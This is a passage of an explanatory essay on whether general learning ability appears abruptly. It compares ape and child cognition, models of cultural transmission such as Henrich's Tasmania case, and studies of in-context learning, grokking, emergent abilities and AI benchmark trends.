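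But needing half as many actions doesn't mean Astra learns better than people. In the card-game example, the prepared learner also needed half as much practice as the fast one, and it had the same score. Astra may have trained on many similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes targeted training as a plausible reason for Opus 5's earlier gain, though Anthropic hadn't explained the gain. Human testers had advantages too, since many must have played video games before. ARC-AGI-3 limits the knowledge a game requires, but it can't measure how much relevant knowledge a player brings.

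ARC Prize says that Astra's results don't show that it is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. The score also doesn't measure whether a model keeps what it learns. A person who worked out a game in March would probably still remember some of it in April, while Astra's memory features cover only the game it is playing. The score counts actions but not the computation used to choose each one.

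A fairer comparison of learning ability would require a record of everything a model had practised before the test. Developers could train two models on the same known data, excluding every similar game, and compare how many actions each model needs in a new game and in another new game a month later. Only the companies that train the largest models could run this experiment on them.

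## What set humans apart from other animals

Researchers can control a learner's background more easily with animals than with a commercial AI model. They know roughly what an ape in a sanctuary or a bee in a laboratory has had a chance to learn, and they can give several species the same unfamiliar task. This lets them test two explanations of the human advantage. One is that people have better individual minds, in which case a young child should outdo an ape at every kind of task. The other is that people are mainly better at passing knowledge on. The child should then be ahead at learning from others, and most other differences should appear only after the child has absorbed much of what its society knows.

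### One set of tests for three species

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Herrmann, Call and colleagues gave 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The children had been talking for about a year but were years from starting school. The apes lived in sanctuaries and care centres and had grown up in close contact with people. Ten tasks were about the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward as it moved or choosing the larger of two amounts. The other six were social, such as following someone's gaze or copying the solution to a puzzle.

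| Correct answers | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causality | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Social learning | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Understanding what others see and want | 65% | 40% | 36% |

The children and the chimpanzees did equally well on the physical tasks, but the children were right about twice as often on the social ones. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that humans don't simply have more general intelligence, because that should have put the children ahead on both. They think children have an early, specialised talent for learning from other people and use it to acquire most other skills from their culture. On this view, a child who grew up outside any culture would develop few of the mental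 skills that distinguish humans.

The results on individual tasks are more mixed. The children beat the chimpanzees on all three groups of social tasks and on four of the ten physical tasks, although The Conversation's *How are Humans Different From Other Animals?* reports that they did better only at social learning. The chimpanzees did better on three physical tasks. The tie on causality depends heavily on one of these, reaching a reward with a stick, which each individual tried only once. About 74% of the chimpanzees succeeded, compared with 23% of the children. On the other three causality tasks, the children averaged 80% and the chimpanzees 63%. Social learning, which accounts for about two thirds of the gap on social tasks, had only three trials.

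Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that children may instead be better at understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. Their study provides good evidence that children learn from others unusually well from an early age. But it compared toddlers with chimpanzees whose average age was ten, and a general advantage might appear only in older children. It might also appear in how quickly children improve with practice, which the tests mostly didn't measure.

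### A mind that can hold more

The psychologists Cantlon and Piantadosi argued for a general advantage of this kind in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* (2024). They reject "silver-bullet" theories, which credit human intelligence to one special ability, such as grammar, imitation or inferring what others think. They think humans have a greater information capacity than other animals, meaning that a human mind can store more information and pass more between its parts in a given time. This could have evolved simply through neurons forming for longer before birth.

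In one task, the subject has to pick the odd one out of three wooden objects. Monkeys needed 3,508 trials to get it right 90% of the time, and chimpanzees needed 2,208. Children aged three to five needed 203 on average, and six-year-olds needed 96. A talent for learning from people can't easily explain why young children learned a rule about wooden objects eleven times faster than chimpanzees. But culture may have helped in another way, because children of that age know words such as "same" and "different", and chimpanzees who have learned symbols for these ideas also do better on related tasks.

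Cantlon and Piantadosi expect small differences in memory to have large effects, because a learner can detect many patterns only by holding several items in mind. For example, a learner has to remember A, B, A, B to tell that the sequence repeats, because A, B, A isn't enough. They tested this with a computer model that searched for rules shorter than the data. When its memory held fewer than four or five items, the model found hardly any rules and could only memorise. With a little more memory, it began to find rules that also applied to longer sequences. In a test of remembering locations in order, baboons could reliably remember only three or four items, while people could remember six.

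They also cite a theorem about computers. A computer whose memory grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of its input's length can recognise only the simplest class of patterns. With slightly more memory, it can recognise patterns outside that class, so a small quantitative change causes a real jump. But the theorem is about how memory grows as inputs get longer, and a brain's memory doesn't grow with the length of a sentence. The theorem is therefore only an analogy for the difference between species.

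Another study came close to giving an ape a human education. Researchers taught a child and a bonobo to use the same keyboard of symbols from the age of three months, then tested both over nine months, starting when they were about two. The child's average utterance grew from 1.9 units of meaning to 3.2, while the bonobo's stayed at about 1.15. The bonobo understood much more than it could produce, and could tell "put some water in the coke" from "put some coke in the water". It had most trouble with long instructions and with requests that named two things at once. One child and one bonobo are limited evidence, but the result suggests that similar data aren't enough for a learner with less memory.

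The theory has more difficulty with the 2007 tests. Too little capacity doesn't easily explain why the chimpanzees matched the children on physical tasks but scored only 10% on copying. Cantlon and Piantadosi answer that learning by watching is especially demanding, because the learner has to follow someone else's actions at someone else's pace. In another experiment, some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys learned the first one or two stages of a puzzle box from others, but only children learned all three. This fits their answer, but it would also fit a special human talent for imitation. Another difficulty for the theory is that chimpanzees sometimes have surprisingly good memories. After a year of practice, they could remember the positions of five briefly flashed numerals about as well as people could.

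No one can yet measure a species' information capacity directly, as Cantlon and Piantadosi admit. Until someone can, better human performance on a task is not necessarily evidence of greater capacity. Still, children learn so fast that it is hard to believe the individual human mind gained only social skills.

### How many people a skill needs

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich puts more weight on the sharing of information across communities and generations, which he considers the source of human brilliance, according to Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023). His earlier paper *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004) models how a group's size affects what it can learn.

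Suppose that everyone in a group tries to copy its best basket maker. Most of their attempts are worse than the original, but luck or a successful experiment makes a few better. The next generation copies the best of these. If there are N learners, a typical copy falls short of the original by α, and β measures how much the copies vary, then the group's average skill changes in each generation by

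−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

The first term is what the group loses through imperfect copying. The second is what it gains by choosing the best person to copy, and it grows with N because the best of a thousand people is usually better than the best of ten. (The number 0.577 comes from the probability curve Henrich assumes.) The gain also grows with β, because when mistakes vary more, they are more likely to include a lucky one worth copying.

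The gain exceeds the loss when N is greater than

e^(α/β − 0.577)

The ratio α/β is high for skills that are difficult to copy. Each increase of 1 in this ratio multiplies the number of learners needed by about 2.7. With skill measured in units of β, the results are as follows:

| α/β | Learners needed | Change per generation with 4,000 learners | Change per generation with 800 learners |
|---|---|---|---|
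| 7 | 620 | +1.87 | +0.26 |
| 8 | 1,670 | +0.87 | −0.74 |
| 9 | 4,550 | −0.13 | −1.74 |

If a group shrank from 4,000 learners to 800, it would keep improving at the easiest skill in the table but begin to lose the middle one, even with no change in anyone's brain.

The equation also allows for better individual minds, which would lower α. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a particular tool has a ratio of 9 for chimpanzees and 4 for humans. Chimpanzees would need 4,550 learners to keep improving it, far more than live in any of their communities, while humans would need only 31. Gradual improvements in copying could carry a species past a break-even point in this way. Better minds and better transmission would then be parts of the same explanation. Cannell's argument doesn't need his full claim about the brain, since the transition could have been cultural even if it depended on better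 individual minds.

Laboratory experiments in which groups of people take turns improving things such as paper planes or baskets broadly support the model. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, a 2024 review, finds that improvements are more likely to accumulate when people can teach or talk to one another, and when groups are larger or only partly connected. People can improve a design without understanding why it works, as long as they copy the successful versions.

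### What happened in Tasmania

Henrich applied his model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tool. People on the mainland had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, nets and barbed spears. The early Tasmanians had made bone tools, but these became rarer and disappeared about 3,500 years ago. Fish bones disappeared from Tasmanian sites at about the same time. Stone tools, which are easier to copy, improved slightly.

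Tasmania had about 4,000 people when Europeans arrived. Henrich subtracts children and older people, and assumes that men and women learned different skills, which leaves about 800 learners for each skill. A group of that size could keep simple skills but would lose harder ones.

Others think the Tasmanians gave up these technologies for good reasons. Grease on the skin may have protected them from the weather better than sewn clothing, and seals may have been better food than fish. Henrich replies that the people of Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, lived in a colder but otherwise similar place and ate similar food, yet they had bows, fishing nets, bone tools and sewn capes. Their population was at least twice as large as the Tasmanians', and they had contact with larger groups to the north. The archaeologist Everett Bassett has suggested that the fish bones came from the stomachs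 of seals, so the Tasmanians may never have fished. Henrich answers that never taking up fishing would be just as puzzling as losing it.

Bone tools became rarer over about 4,500 years, a much slower decline than his model predicts with 800 learners and a ratio of 8. With those values, average skill falls by 0.74β per generation. The best of 800 people would be about 6.7β above average, so after nine generations, or roughly 225 years, the best toolmaker would be only as good as the average one had been at the start. The model can produce the slower decline if the skill was only just too hard for 800 people to maintain, or if it became easier to copy as the tools became cruder.

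In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), Krist Vaesen and colleagues argue that models like Henrich's link population size to cultural complexity only under implausible conditions, and that the models' predictions conflict with the archaeological and ethnographic evidence. One doubtful assumption is that everyone can identify and copy the most skilled person in the whole population. If each learner can choose only among the 50 adults they know, N is 50, whether the population is 500 or 50,000.

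The evidence from other societies is mixed. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared the fishing tools of ten Pacific island societies in 2010 and found more kinds of tool where there were more people. Malekula had 13 kinds and about 1,100 people, while Hawaii had 71 kinds and about 275,000. Studies of hunter-gatherers have mostly found no such link. Henrich and several colleagues replied to Vaesen that the number of people who learn from one another matters more than the number who live in a place. This seems right, but it makes the theory harder to test, because there is no record of who learned from whom in prehistoric Tasmania.

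Whatever caused the losses, the Tasmanians had the same kind of brain as other people, so the difference between 24 kinds of tool and several hundred must come from something other than individual minds. But that difference is tiny compared with the one between any human society and any group of chimpanzees. Population size may therefore explain why some human cultures have more technology than others, but not why humans have so much in the first place.

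### Learning what they could not invent

Two experiments published in March 2024 suggest that some other animals can learn skills from each other that they couldn't discover alone. If so, this kind of transmission isn't unique to humans.

In *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, Van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024) gave a puzzle box to two groups of chimpanzees, 66 animals in total. To get peanuts, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer and hold it open, put the ball inside, and close the drawer. None worked this out in three months. The researchers then taught one chimpanzee in each group, and 14 others learned the skill.

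Alice Bridges and colleagues ran a similar experiment with bumblebees, which had to open a box by pushing one tab out of the way and then another to reach a drop of sugar water. Bees without a teacher failed to open the box in up to 24 days. Pushing the first tab earned nothing by itself, so the researchers had to reward that step temporarily to train demonstrators. About a third of the untrained bees that foraged with these demonstrators learned both steps without ever receiving the extra reward.

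These results count against the idea that only humans can learn what they would not have invented. But a chimpanzee that fails to invent something in three months might still invent it later. If the two groups together produced one inventor per year on average, there would be a 78% chance of seeing none in three months. Captive apes do sometimes reinvent skills that look cultural. *Exploring the role of individual learning in animal tool-use*, a 2020 review, describes chimpanzees that worked out part of a complicated tool sequence alone, and one group in which some individuals eventually discovered the whole behaviour without a demonstrator.

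Chimpanzees also have clear limits in learning from others. In the 2023 study *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn how to make and use sharp stone tools*, four chimpanzees received six kinds of help, including full demonstrations by people, and none of them learned. Human ancestors were making such tools more than two and a half million years ago.

In both 2024 experiments, humans devised the skill that the animals learned. The bees could pass on a two-step skill, but wild bees would probably never have acquired one like it. This suggests that many animals may be limited less by their ability to copy than by a shortage of new behaviors worth copying.

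### Accumulation that can run out

Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, go further and argue that animals also accumulate culture. ASU News' *What makes human culture unique?* (2024) mentions humpback whale songs, which spread between groups and become more complex over time. Chimpanzees have passed on tool use for thousands of years, perhaps millions. Morgan and Feldman also consider inheritance outside culture. A young leafcutter ant queen, for example, takes some of her mother's fungus with her to start a new colony. Ants have handed down this fungus for millions of years, and it has changed a great deal.

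Some of these cases are weaker than they sound. Jenny Allen and colleagues found in 2018 that whale songs become more complex, but that the whales replace them with simpler ones every few years. *The transition from animal to human culture*, a 2023 simulation study, argues that animal traditions generally persist without improving. The disagreement is partly about definitions. *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission*, from 2025, still uses the older idea that cumulative culture produces behaviour "that no single human individual could invent". A chimpanzee tradition could not easily pass that test, because the standard is what a human could invent alone, not what a chimpanzee could.

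Morgan and Feldman consider seven other explanations for the power of human culture. Three are that people pass on what they acquire during their lives, learn from people who aren't their parents, and look for improvements deliberately instead of waiting for random ones. None of these is exclusive to humans. Some animals pass on acquired chemical changes that affect how their genes work, whales learn songs from unrelated whales, and chimpanzees fishing for termites don't choose their tools at random. Three more are that culture affects how well individuals survive, how far their genes spread, and the course of evolution, but other kinds of inheritance can have such effects too.

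They favour the remaining explanation, that human culture is unique because the range of things it can change is open-ended. Animal cultures affect only a few kinds of behaviour, such as feeding and courtship, while human culture covers cooking, law, music, mathematics and a growing list of other activities.

*Cultural evolution of systematically structured behaviour in a non-human primate* (2014) illustrates the difference with an experiment on baboons. Each baboon briefly saw four lit squares on a grid of 16 and then tried to touch the same squares. Its answers, including its mistakes, became the patterns for the next baboon. The patterns gradually became more regular and easier to copy, so useful changes accumulated without any special human ability. But there are only 1,820 ways to choose four squares out of 16, so the baboons could not have produced anything beyond those patterns, however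 many took part.

Derex (2022), in *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena*, makes a similar distinction within technology. People can get better at using natural effects they already know, or start using new ones. A bow maker who tries better woods and shapes is making better use of elasticity, and will eventually approach the best possible bow. Gunpowder uses a different effect, which makes a new range of designs possible. Derex thinks human culture is open-ended because people keep finding new effects to use.

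### Plans inside plans

Morgan and Feldman suspect that animal cultures have a limited range because animals can't easily imagine long sequences of actions with goals inside other goals. Morgan's example is making breakfast for his sons. Getting out the bowls and pots, cooking the food and serving it are separate goals, and each requires several steps in the right order. People can keep adding steps and layers to a plan like this.

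Layers matter because they let an animal build longer plans without thinking more steps ahead. An animal with 20 basic actions that can plan three steps ahead has 20³ = 8,000 possible plans. If it could plan four steps ahead, it would have 160,000. If it still plans only three steps ahead but can treat any plan it has learned as a single action, it can combine three of its 8,000 plans into a longer one, which gives 512 billion possibilities. It can then use those as parts of still longer plans. Reusing whole plans therefore removes the limit on the number of possible plans, which a better memory would only raise, much as positional notation removed the limit on written numbers.

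This mechanism brings Morgan and Feldman close to Cantlon and Piantadosi, who also observe that animals rarely use one tool to make another. Cantlon and Piantadosi think layered planning requires only extra memory, not a new mechanism in the brain. They cite a study in which macaques learned to organise sequences into layers, though the macaques needed more training than people did. If this view is right, a gradual increase in capacity could have made culture open-ended, and Cannell could still say that the human brain is only a larger primate brain. If layered planning needed a new mechanism, Ruthenis would be closer to the truth, and evolution would have had to produce that mechanism before human culture could become open-ended.

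The evidence favours gradual change in the underlying abilities. Apes and monkeys show some ability in nearly every area that people have proposed as uniquely human, including imitation, tool use and simple grammar. But there could still be a threshold in overall capability, because in both Henrich's model and the arithmetic of layered plans, a modest improvement in the underlying abilities can have a very large effect.

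### Universal, or only without a known limit

An open-ended process can keep producing new things forever without producing everything. Someone who writes down only even numbers will never run out of them, but will never write a 7. Human culture might be like this, so even if people kept inventing new things forever, that wouldn't show that culture could produce every possible invention.

Human culture is already universal for at least one class, since people could work through any computer program by hand. Nobody has shown that it is universal for broader classes, such as every useful technology that physics allows.

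The historical record can't settle the matter. Early humans made similar stone hand axes for more than a million years, and an observer at the time would probably have concluded that their culture had reached its limit, while someone who looks only at the last three centuries might conclude that there is no limit. Even the claim that technology keeps getting more complex is hard to support. *Complexity and technological evolution*, a 2017 paper, points out that one classic study only counted important discoveries in eleven academic fields. The count rose, but that doesn't show that the discoveries became more complex.

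Human learning also has plausible limits. *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution* modelled one in 2011, the growing effort needed to learn what is already known. Cantlon and Piantadosi believe that some patterns are too long or complex for people to comprehend. Most people get lost in a sentence such as "The senator the chef the mouse saw attacked laughed".

Culture can overcome many individual limits through writing, specialisation and better notation. For example, no single person needs to understand every part of an airliner. A limit on individual minds would restrict culture only if some idea couldn't be broken into pieces that people can handle separately.

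To show that culture is universal for some class, someone would have to prove that people can build every member of the class from steps they can already perform and pass on. Layered planning comes fairly close for sequences of actions, because people could in principle assemble any finite sequence from shorter ones. If people repeatedly failed to learn a useful technique despite good teaching, much as the four chimpanzees failed to learn to make stone tools, that would be evidence of a limit.

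Comparing human societies is unlikely to reveal a technique that all of them missed and none could learn to use. Farming arose independently in several parts of the world, and people in Mesopotamia and Central America invented writing without contact with each other. This suggests that major inventions don't depend on one lucky individual. But all these people had the same kind of brain, so they would also have had the same blind spots, and it would probably take a different kind of mind to find such a technique.

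## Whether general learning appears abruptly in trained models

Researchers can train a small neural network hundreds of times, changing one thing each time, and record when it starts to learn in a new way, which is impossible with human evolution. They also choose all the data the network is trained on, so they know whether a task is new to it.

In-context learning is the closest thing in these experiments to a learned ability to learn, because training, not a programmer, produces the procedure that uses examples in a model's input to improve its answers.

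### From memorising to learning

In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) investigated when such a procedure becomes general. They made new tasks from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. For each task, they replaced every pixel with a fixed random mixture of all the pixels and shuffled the labels, so that every 3 might count as a 7. They then trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on these tasks. A transformer received up to 100 scrambled images in a row and had to guess each label after seeing the correct labels of the earlier images.

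The test for learning compared a model's accuracy on the last image with its accuracy on the first. A model that has memorised a task does well from the start, so the examples do not improve its accuracy.

With few training tasks, the models memorised them all. With more tasks, they performed poorly at the start of each sequence and then improved, but only on tasks from their training, so they were using the examples to recognise which known task they faced. With at least 8,192 (2¹³) tasks, they also improved on scramblings they had never seen, and even on scrambled pictures of clothing.

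After 99 examples, a model trained only on digits could correctly label 74% of new digits, 62% of clothing pictures and 19% of small colour photographs, where guessing would score 10%. A standard human-designed training method scored 70%, 51% and 15% from the same number of examples. The procedure the model had learned was slightly better, but neither scored far above guessing on photographs.

This change meets the definition of a transition, at least for scrambled images. An ordinary network that sees one image at a time must grow in proportion to the number of tasks it fits. Kirsch and colleagues found no clear limit to the number of tasks a transformer could handle once it had switched to learning. The network design and training method stayed the same, and more varied data produced the general procedure. General data and a general algorithm may therefore be two stages of one process rather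 than rival explanations.

The switch was abrupt in some ways. For each number of tasks, 32 models were trained. Around 6,000 tasks, almost all of them fell into two distinct groups, those that had memorised and those that had learned. Within a run, a model could make almost no progress for about 35,000 training steps and then improve sharply.

But whether the ability appeared suddenly or gradually depended on the training data. The switch was much smoother with pictures of clothing. When the researchers kept the labels in the same order for part of each training batch, the long wait disappeared and the models moved smoothly from memorising to learning.

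A network's memory, meaning the amount of information it could carry from one example to the next, predicted its learning better than its number of weights did. This is roughly what Cantlon and Piantadosi would expect.

### A threshold in the number of tasks

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) uses a type of problem whose best possible strategy is known. It is a bit like working out the prices of eight products from receipts that show only quantities and totals, with small errors in the totals. Each task has its own hidden list of eight prices. The model sees up to 16 receipts and must predict the next total.

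A model could do this in two ways. A memoriser compares the receipts with every price list from its training and favours those that fit best. The model could instead use ridge regression, a standard statistical method that allows any possible list but slightly favours prices near zero.

Suppose there is only one product, training included only the prices 1 and 3, and the true price is now 2.5. If every receipt shows one item for exactly 2.5, and both strategies allow for errors of the size used in the experiment, their estimates are as follows:

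| Receipts seen | Memoriser | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.96 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 2.35 |
| 16 | 3.00 | 2.46 |

The memoriser is slightly closer after one receipt, but more receipts only make it surer of the wrong answer.

Raventós and colleagues measured the average squared difference between a transformer's predictions and those of two strategies, the memoriser and ridge regression. With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the memoriser. With more tasks, it moved gradually towards ridge regression, so its performance alone showed no sharp break.

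The threshold appeared when the researchers increased the amount of data for each task. Below about 2¹⁴ (16,384) tasks, more data made memorising easier, as expected. Above 2¹⁵ (32,768) tasks, it made the transformer more like ridge regression, even though memorising would have given it a better score on its training tasks. The researchers infer that the gradual change would become perfectly sharp with unlimited data per task.

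The threshold varied with the setup. In a smaller transformer, it was between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks. Penalising large weights lowered it, and doubling the number of hidden prices roughly doubled it. This increase is surprisingly small, given that the number of price lists needed to cover all the possibilities grows exponentially with the number of prices.

Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, offer a less dramatic explanation based on kernel machines, which are simpler learners that can't develop new internal features. As the amount of data grew, a kernel machine trained on only 16 tasks first learned the average task, then came close to the general solution, and finally memorised the tasks. They found that the general solution is roughly a simplified version of the memorised one, so a learner can generalise because it hasn't finished memorising.

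Raventós and colleagues had considered something similar and trained their smaller transformers for four times as long. The threshold didn't move, but that may not have been long enough. Turnbull and Simon also substantially delayed memorisation in transformers without adding any tasks, by making the statistics of the training tasks closer to those of a bell curve. The number of tasks may have mattered mainly because a large random sample resembles the bell curve it comes from.

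If Turnbull and Simon are right, a system can behave like a general learner without containing a separate general mechanism, which is a problem for Ruthenis's view. But real transformers may contain such a mechanism. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) trained small transformers on sequences such as the rolls of biased dice. The same model could recognise familiar dice and work out the bias of new ones. It represented new dice along internal directions nearly perpendicular to those for familiar dice, and the directions for new dice appeared only when training included enough different dice.

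### How far the learning reaches

The new price lists in the 2023 experiment came from the same bell curve as the training lists. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) instead withheld a whole region of tasks from training. Goddard, Smith and colleagues represented each task as an arrow of fixed length in ten dimensions, so the tips of all the arrows formed a sphere. They trained transformers on arrows within a certain angle of one direction and tested them on arrows pointing in all directions.

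Transformers trained on angles up to about 120° did well only inside the training region. Those trained on wider regions did about equally well over the whole sphere, including on arrows that pointed almost directly away from the centre of the region. The number of layers and the number of dimensions hardly affected the angle at which this change occurred, but noisy data raised it to about 135°.

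The result is less impressive than it sounds, because a region of 120° covers three quarters of an ordinary sphere and about 94% of a sphere in ten dimensions, so the transformers had only 6% of tasks left to reach. Inside their own region, the specialised transformers also beat a standard general method when they had few examples, which Goldfeder and colleagues could cite as a case where specialising helps.

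*The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer boundary in a simplified transformer. The model could handle any combination of components from its training tasks, even combinations it had never seen, but it couldn't handle new components. For example, a model trained on some shops that sell apples and bread and others that sell bread and milk could work out the prices in a shop that sells all three, but not the price of cheese.

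Transformers can also fail when only the scale or range of the numbers changes. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) found that their performance collapsed when researchers scaled up the outputs or widened the range of the inputs, in settings where classical statistical methods generalise exactly. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) likewise found that transformers were brittle compared with gradient descent, a standard method that improves an answer in small steps. So a transformer can closely match a general method on familiar problems without having learned it.

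Some of these limits may be avoidable. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) analyses long tasks that were absent from training but that a plan can split into familiar steps, and gives a theory of when in-context learning could succeed at them. Such plans resemble the layered plans that Morgan and Feldman consider important in human culture. They could let a model do many more tasks, though only those made of steps it can already handle.

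### Watching a mechanism form

Ruthenis expects a general mechanism to form before its effects appear. Something like this happens in grokking, where a network gets its training examples right early on, fails on new examples for a long time, and then improves on them quite suddenly.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied small transformers that learned to add the way hours add on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. They found that the networks turned addition into rotation around a circle. Although performance on new examples improved suddenly, this algorithm had developed gradually while the networks were still failing on them. Training later removed the parts of the networks that held memorised answers.

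Such measures are of limited use as a warning. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that researchers usually derive them from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages. This would be hard to do for a mechanism nobody had seen before. Grokking may also be a poor model of how learning to learn begins, since Kirsch and colleagues tried and failed to produce grokking in transformers that had memorised their tasks.

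Induction heads are more closely connected to in-context learning. An induction head is a part of a transformer that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts the word that followed it. If a story has mentioned "Ana Kovac", the model will predict "Kovac" after the next "Ana".

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes a distinct period of training in which induction heads form and in-context learning improves. No scheduled change in the training settings explained the timing. Afterwards, the models were worse at predicting a word that broke an earlier pattern, as one would expect from a mechanism that copies. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) measured the strength of the heads directly and found that they emerged fairly suddenly, at the same time as a sudden improvement on the task.

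A sudden change is only fast compared with the rest of training, because each training step changes the weights only slightly. It can also be predictable. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that the time until an induction head appears in a simplified transformer grows with the square of the input's length.

### Jumps that come from the measure

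A similar dispute concerns large language models. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Such an ability could not be predicted just by extrapolating from the smaller models.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises an objection that Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues raised in 2023. They argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a task takes several steps, and an answer counts only if every step is right. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of completing n steps is pⁿ:

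| Accuracy per step | Success on 10 steps | Success on 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | practically 0 |
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The ten-step score is almost zero when each step is 50% accurate and close to mastery when each step is 99% accurate, so it can appear to jump even if the accuracy of each step improved steadily. When researchers use a smoother measure, such as the probability a model gives to each correct word, many of the jumps disappear.

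*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) describes a case that fits this explanation. Among 19 models, scores stayed near zero until training used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, then rose sharply. But a trend fitted to the weaker models correctly predicted how well the stronger ones would do at every step except the last, which in one set of problems was a simple division. The larger models probably did better at that step because they had made fewer mistakes in the earlier steps, not because they had suddenly learned to divide.

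One reply is that some tasks require every step to be right. A single false step invalidates a proof, for example, so a jump in the score can be a real jump in usefulness. But the table also suggests a way to distinguish such a jump from the arrival of a general ability. If small errors explain the jumps, short tasks should become possible before longer ones, each at its own level of accuracy. A single new general ability should make many unrelated tasks of different lengths possible at about the same time.

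Another reply is that some jumps remain when ability is measured differently. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes work by Du and colleagues, who compared models by their loss, a measure of how badly they predict text, instead of by size. They found that abilities appeared when the loss fell to a tipping point, even when they used continuous measures of performance.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, adds that training runs which differ only in their random starting point can split into two groups, much as the digit-learning transformers did. The average across runs can then hide a jump. If one run in ten finds the general solution at one size and nine in ten find it at a larger size, the average score may rise smoothly between the two sizes, even though each run either finds the solution or doesn't. The shape of a score curve, whether smooth or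 jagged, therefore doesn't prove whether learning was gradual or sudden.

### From small models to language models

The small experiments show that training on varied tasks can produce a learning procedure that nobody designed, and that it can do so at a fairly definite point. They can't show where that point would be for a language model, or whether there is only one. Raventós and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how to divide ordinary text into tasks and count them. Their threshold also rose about eightfold between two transformers, both tiny by current standards, so extrapolating it to a leading model would be little better than guessing.

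A deeper difference is that the receipt problem has a known best method, so researchers can check whether a model's answers match it. They have no practical equivalent for chemistry, law and carpentry together. A language model might cross separate thresholds for many families of tasks, and its overall generality would then rise gradually, as *If Anyone Builds It* describes.

Two direct tests of in-context learning in February found large gaps in language models' abilities. *CL-bench* (2026) gave models 500 documents containing knowledge they needed for 1,899 tasks, and the best model, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of them. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) found that openly available models could represent a new pattern internally and still fail to use it, and that even leading reasoning models were unreliable with such patterns. Both tests are weak evidence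 about current models because they predate the rise in the leading ARC-AGI-3 score from under 1% to more than 60%.

### A faster rise since 2024

If general learning had appeared abruptly in large AI systems, their overall progress might show a break. Epoch AI's *Epoch impact report 2025* describes an index that combines each model's results on at least four tests, drawn from a pool of more than three dozen. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best score on this index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards.

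In a later analysis, Epoch AI found that this faster rise has been steady, with the best score increasing in a straight line by 14 points a year since September 2024. That month, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Models without this kind of reasoning improved by 6 points a year. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* also reports that progress accelerated by 40% in October 2024 on a measure from the organisation METR, which estimates how long a task AI systems can complete.

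A steeper line is not by itself a transition. If t is the number of years, the index went from

score = start + 8t

to

score = new start + 15t

which is the same equation with a larger rate. The stronger case for a transition is that the mechanism may have changed. The faster rise began at about the time developers started to rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries to solve problems and training strengthens whatever succeeds. The slower progress of models without reasoning suggests that the new methods caused much of the acceleration. But whether this is a new mechanism or a better way to train the same kind of network depends on how finely one describes it.

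The straight line is also weak evidence about the growth equation, because a point on the index does not represent a fixed amount of ability. If some underlying ability doubled every year and the index added 14 points for each doubling, the index would still rise in a straight line. The date of the break is uncertain too. Epoch AI warns against relying on scores from before 2023, and two straight lines will fit a gentle curve better than one, even though the curve has no break.

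The acceleration may not have been general either. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* cautions that progress may not have sped up on tasks whose answers are hard to check. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answers, as it often can in mathematics and programming. A new general ability to learn should have helped with hard-to-check tasks too.

A further acceleration may have begun inside the companies. Globaia cites a METR assessment from 5 November 2026, which estimated that progress at Anthropic had become about twice as fast. The evidence included unreleased models, and METR said that the public had to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal. Another doubling of the rate would not change the form of the equation unless each gain in ability also made the next one come faster.

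## Whether AI systems can accumulate knowledge without people

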